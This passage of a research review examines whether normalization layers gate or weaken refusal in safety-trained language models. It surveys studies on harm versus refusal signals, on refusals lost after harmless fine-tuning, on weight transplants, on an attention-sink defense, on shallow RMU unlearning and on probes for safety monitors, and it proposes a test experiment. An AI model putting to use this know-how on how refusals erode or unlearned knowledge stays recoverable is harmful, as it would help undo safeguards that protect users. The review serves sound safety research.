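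Attention can also change the balance, because each token has its own divisor. If the token that carries the harm signal has an attention score of 4 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0, it gets 73 percent of the attention. Doubling its divisor halves its key, which lowers its score to 2 and its share to 27 percent. Its value vector is also halved, so the token contributes less than a fifth of what it did before.

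These examples show only that the effect is possible. A larger divisor weakens the signal for a request's topic as much as the signal for its harmfulness, and the model needs the topic to give a useful answer. Normalization could therefore remove the refusal and leave a competent answer only if refusal depended more steeply on signal strength than answering does, or if the model got the topic from other tokens.

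Yin and colleagues also cite Baroni and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 models predict text almost as well without LayerNorm. But GPT-2 has no safety training, so that result can't show how normalization affects refusal. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not carry over to the Llama models they studied, which use RMSNorm, and they call for experiments that test RMSNorm's effect on safety directly. Their own experiments on attention heads used complete models with every RMSNorm layer active, so the results can show that heads matter but can't rule out that normalization matters too.

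*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) lists normalization among the theoretical sources of refusal failure, but its experiments point mainly to a mismatch between harm recognition and refusal at the end of the network.

### Harm signals and refusal signals

Attenuation would require a model to represent harm without refusing. Several studies find that models do this, but mostly in ways that can't be explained by dividing every component of an activation vector by the same number.

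Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Linear probes trained on the blocks' outputs could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and the further training did not systematically improve this. However, it made the MLPs push more strongly toward refusal on harmful prompts in all 18 pairs. The median share of this push from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 percent.

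Weng and colleagues measured how much each block pushes toward refusal by applying the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream before and after the block, then recording how much the logits of refusal tokens rose relative to those of compliance tokens. This measure depends both on what the block writes and on how it changes the normalization's divisor. Suppose one refusal token's logit exceeds one compliance token's by 4, and the next block adds a vector that is half as long as the stream, at right angles to it, and unrelated to either token. The larger divisor reduces the lead to about 3.6, so the block seems to push against refusal by 0.4.

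The divisor is unlikely to explain the main result. As a control, Weng and colleagues also measured how strongly the MLPs promoted 16 matched sets of unrelated tokens. The MLPs promoted refusal tokens 1.10 times as strongly as unrelated tokens in the base models, and 4.20 times as strongly after training. A smaller divisor would have strengthened both by the same factor, so the direction of the MLPs' outputs must have changed.

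Weng and colleagues also followed six reasoning models through their answers. The probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed strongly toward refusal only when the answer began. This is a kind of gating, since the same information has different effects at different positions. But the MLPs may have learned to respond to the markers between reasoning and answer, and the researchers did not report the normalization divisors at either point.

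Other studies find a difference in direction rather than strength. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal in an OLMo model depends on a narrow harm signal, even though the model represents moral content more broadly. Dividing by a normalization factor would weaken all of that content together, so the selectivity must come from the weights. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B differ most in late layers, so an input can activate one without the other regardless of the vector's length.

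*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests in conversation with harmful requests that the model handles through tools. A harm direction taken from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was between 0.76 and 0.91. The harm directions for the two settings were not identical, and a change in the normalization divisor alone can't explain this, because it rescales a vector without changing its direction.

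Evidence also suggests that signal strength matters. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that the number of refusals in Llama 3 rose and fell with the strength of one middle layer's weights. Attenuation depends on this kind of sensitivity, but the experiment changed the strength through the weights, not normalization.

### Refusal signals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A version of the Llama model with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it gave unsafe answers to 59.6 percent of those prompts. For comparison, a version trained on science questions lost 13.5 percentage points of accuracy on those questions after the same fine-tuning.

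Guo and colleagues then applied the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after every layer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and reached a higher level. The refusal signal had therefore survived, but a stronger compliance signal overrode it. The divisor used for these logits can't explain why compliance won, because it would have scaled both equally. Divisors in earlier layers could still have affected what the blocks wrote to the stream.

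In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues copied the stream at the first answer position from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying it after the last layer restored 96.9 percent of the original difference between refusal and compliance. Copying it there would restore nearly the whole difference no matter which layer had caused the damage, because the logits at this position depend only on the copied vector and the weights after it. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the last layer's computation is the dominant cause of the lost refusals.

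In the experiment, only the final RMSNorm and the unembedding come after the copied vector, and both kept their fine-tuned weights. Changes to the final gains and the unembedding therefore account for only about 3 percent of the difference. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the final divisor, because RMSNorm computes it from the copied vector. However, copying the fine-tuned model's vector into the original model made compliance stronger than refusal. A change in the vector's length alone can't do that, so the two models' vectors must have pointed in different directions.

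Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how strongly small changes to a set of weights can affect the probability of a refusal. After fine-tuning, sharpness in the last MLP's output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 for correct answers in the science comparison. They measured sharpness for attention and MLP matrices but not for normalization gains.

The final divisor could also affect this measurement, because it weakens the gradient that reaches the last MLP. Sharpness depends on the square of the gradient, so a divisor about 3.3 times smaller would be enough to raise it by a factor of 11.2. A simpler explanation is that the gradient for a refusal is close to zero while the model confidently predicts one, and grows once it stops.

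Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Beginning each answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without retraining, lowered the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. Both results suggest the fine-tuned model still represented harm, although a model may also continue a refusal simply because the answer already begins with one.

### Transplanting weights from a safety-trained model

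In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They took a model without safety training and replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained version. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based pair on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, and used a similar filter to find harmless prompts that might cause unnecessary refusals.

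| Transplanted matrices | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLP matrices transferred far more refusals, including unnecessary ones, than the attention matrices. They also did better in a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested on smaller sets of prompts.

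Zong and colleagues did not test normalization. They replaced four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in each layer but kept every normalization gain from the model without safety training. They could test the gains by transplanting all seven matrices in every layer and leaving the gains unchanged. If this hybrid refused nearly all 100 harmful prompts, the gains would hardly matter for refusal. If it refused far fewer, the missing refusals would have to depend on the gains, the embeddings, the unembedding or other weights left in place.

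The MLPs could also act partly through the normalization divisors, since new MLP weights change the norm of the residual stream that later layers receive. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the direction of the MLPs' outputs.

The most effective group of four MLP layers was layers 8 to 11. Weng and colleagues found most of the push toward refusal much later, in the last quarter of the network. The results are compatible because the methods measure different things. The middle layers may change the harm signal that later MLPs convert into refusal tokens. Layers 8 to 11 alone produced only 13 refusals, so much of the behavior depends on other layers.

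### A defense that uses attention sinks

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a defense based on attention sinks. They measure how much attention each head gives the sink when a harmful prompt is followed by a harmful answer and when it is followed by a refusal. During fine-tuning, they penalize every head that gives the sink more attention with the harmful answer than with the refusal.

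The paper tests the method on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 training examples. Most were math problems, and 0 to 20 percent were harmful. Without a defense, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.5 percent of new harmful prompts. (This is the average of the paper's five scores, which the paper lists as 23.1.) With the defense, the average was 8.4 percent, and math accuracy was slightly higher (68.7 percent compared with 65.6). The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where 8.2 percent of answers were unsafe, compared with 9.5 percent for the best alternative defense, but the alternative had higher math accuracy (80.4 percent compared with 77.1).

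The method changes the proportions that softmax produces, not the divisors in normalization layers. It is still relevant to gating because the attention sink's share controls how much a head contributes. If a larger sink share makes a head's output smaller, the penalty should leave heads more active on harmful answers than on refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the heads retain more refusal-related information after training.

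The evidence on individual heads is also unclear. According to a figure caption and the paper's later argument, disabling the heads that give the sink more attention on harmful answers makes the model less harmful, but one sentence has the opposite result, probably by mistake. The defense may also work for a more general reason, since the penalty limits how fine-tuning can change the model and uses extra examples of harmful answers and refusals. Liu and colleagues did not measure head outputs or stream lengths, which would help distinguish these explanations.

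### Unlearning with a long added vector

Developers create the closest known case of content-dependent gating on purpose, when they use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. RMU, one of the most widely used unlearning methods, trains the model to move its residual stream toward a fixed random vector whenever it processes hazardous text.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* concludes that RMU works mainly by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream in hazardous contexts, which makes the output incoherent. Much of the knowledge remains, but some is inaccessible even without the junk.

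Normalization would help such a vector mask the rest of the stream, as it does with a strong steering vector. If the added vector is 10 times as long as the original content and at right angles to it, tokens with unrelated content have a cosine similarity of 0.99. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing all hazardous text to a single point, so that later layers must treat it all the same way. After normalization, a long shared vector has almost the same effect, even if the original content is still in the stream.

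*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers some support for this account. It finds that unlearning can work well when the target vector is longer than the model's usual vector for the hazardous text. If training completely replaced the usual vector with the target, the target's length would not affect the next block, because normalization removes differences in length. The benefit of a long target therefore suggests that some of the old content remains and the target outweighs it.

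The direction of the added vector can also matter, not only its length. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a related method that adds a large vector when features for hazardous topics become active. If the vector worked only by raising the normalization divisor, a random direction should work equally well. Random directions did work roughly as well in one model, but in Gemma 2 2B they made unlearning much less effective and did more damage to the model's other predictions.

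These experiments show that a model can learn to write a large vector in response to hazardous content, but not how much of the effect comes from the divisor. A researcher could measure this by leaving the added vector in place and holding the later divisors at their values from before unlearning. The original content would then keep its strength, and any remaining damage would come from the added vector. Unlike RMU, normal safety training doesn't directly reward the model for writing such a large vector to its residual stream.

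### Probes before and after normalization

A probe on the residual stream can show that harm information is present, but not that the next block receives it at a useful strength. Suppose a harm feature usually measures 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, and a probe flags values above 4. On an unusual harmful prompt, the feature still measures 6, but normalization divides the stream by twice the usual amount. A probe that reads the stream before normalization detects the harm, but after normalization the feature measures 3 on the scale of the other prompts, so a probe with the same threshold misses it.

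Whether to read a representation before or after normalization depends on the purpose. A safety monitor should detect harm even if the model fails to act on it, so it benefits from the earlier reading. The later reading is closer to what the next block uses, so it should be more helpful for explaining why the model didn't refuse.

Even a probe placed after normalization can miss attenuation. Doubling the divisor on every prompt halves the feature's values, but harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUROC doesn't change. A newly trained probe can also compensate with larger weights. To detect attenuation, researchers need to compare the feature's size, not just how well a probe separates the prompts.

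A probe on the stream could also rely on a channel that the next normalization layer's gain multiplies by 0.004, as happens in one of the models with an outlier channel. The information would then be easy to detect before normalization but almost absent from the block's input. A probe meant to show what a block receives should therefore use the vector after the gains are applied.

A probe on the unnormalized stream can also use the vector's length, which the next block can't. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this limitation of the blocks "layernorm blindness". In experiments by Aparin and Gaintseva, length alone barely predicted truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. This is weak evidence against gating, because if the divisor responded strongly to toxic text, length should have predicted toxicity. But toxic text isn't the same as a harmful request, and the divisor could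 also differ at other tokens or layers.

Length also affects how researchers find and test harm directions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes its refusal direction as a difference of averages, like the directions used for steering. Prompts with longer vectors can have more influence on these averages, even though normalization removes the extra length. In one experiment, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) scales the harm vectors it adds in proportion to the stream's length, as some steering methods do.

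### An experiment that would test gating

A direct test would exchange the divisors of harmful and harmless prompts and measure whether the model's refusals change. The prompts should form pairs that differ in only a few words and have the same number of tokens, so that each token has a partner. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, two of the benchmarks that Zong and colleagues used, contain paired prompts that could serve as a starting point. The test would have four steps:

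1. Run both prompts of each pair and record the divisor of every normalization layer at every token.
2. Run each prompt again with its partner's divisors, and let the model compute everything else as usual.
3. Measure the logit difference between refusal and compliance at the start of the answer, and count refusals in complete answers.
4. Repeat the exchange for one layer at a time, to find out where any effect occurs.

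If the recorded divisors hardly differ within pairs, gating by the divisor is unlikely to explain why the model refuses one prompt and not the other. If they do differ, exchanging them tests whether the difference matters. If the divisors gate refusal, the model should be more likely to refuse the harmless prompt when given the harmful prompt's divisors, less likely to refuse the harmful prompt when given the harmless prompt's divisors, or both.

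The exchange could also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to harm. If a token's own divisor is 10 and its partner's is 12, the next block receives a vector at 83 percent of its standard length, which never happens in normal use. Researchers would therefore also need to exchange divisors between two harmful prompts and between two harmless ones. The original exchange would support gating only if it changed refusals more than these controls did. Exchanging only the final RMSNorm's divisor provides another check, since it can change the size of the refusal token's lead but not its sign.

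The same setup could test for concealment by comparing a component's effect with the divisors frozen and with them recomputed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for confidence neurons. A component that affected refusal only when the model recomputed the divisors would be acting through normalization. Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in GPT-2 Small to study backup heads, and found that also freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts made little further difference to how well they could identify the backups.

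Removing normalization from a safety-trained model would be a less reliable test than exchanging the divisors, which leaves all the weights unchanged. The known removal methods need fine-tuning, and results from Guo and colleagues show that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to weaken refusals. A model might then refuse less often because of the fine-tuning, even if its divisors had never affected refusal.
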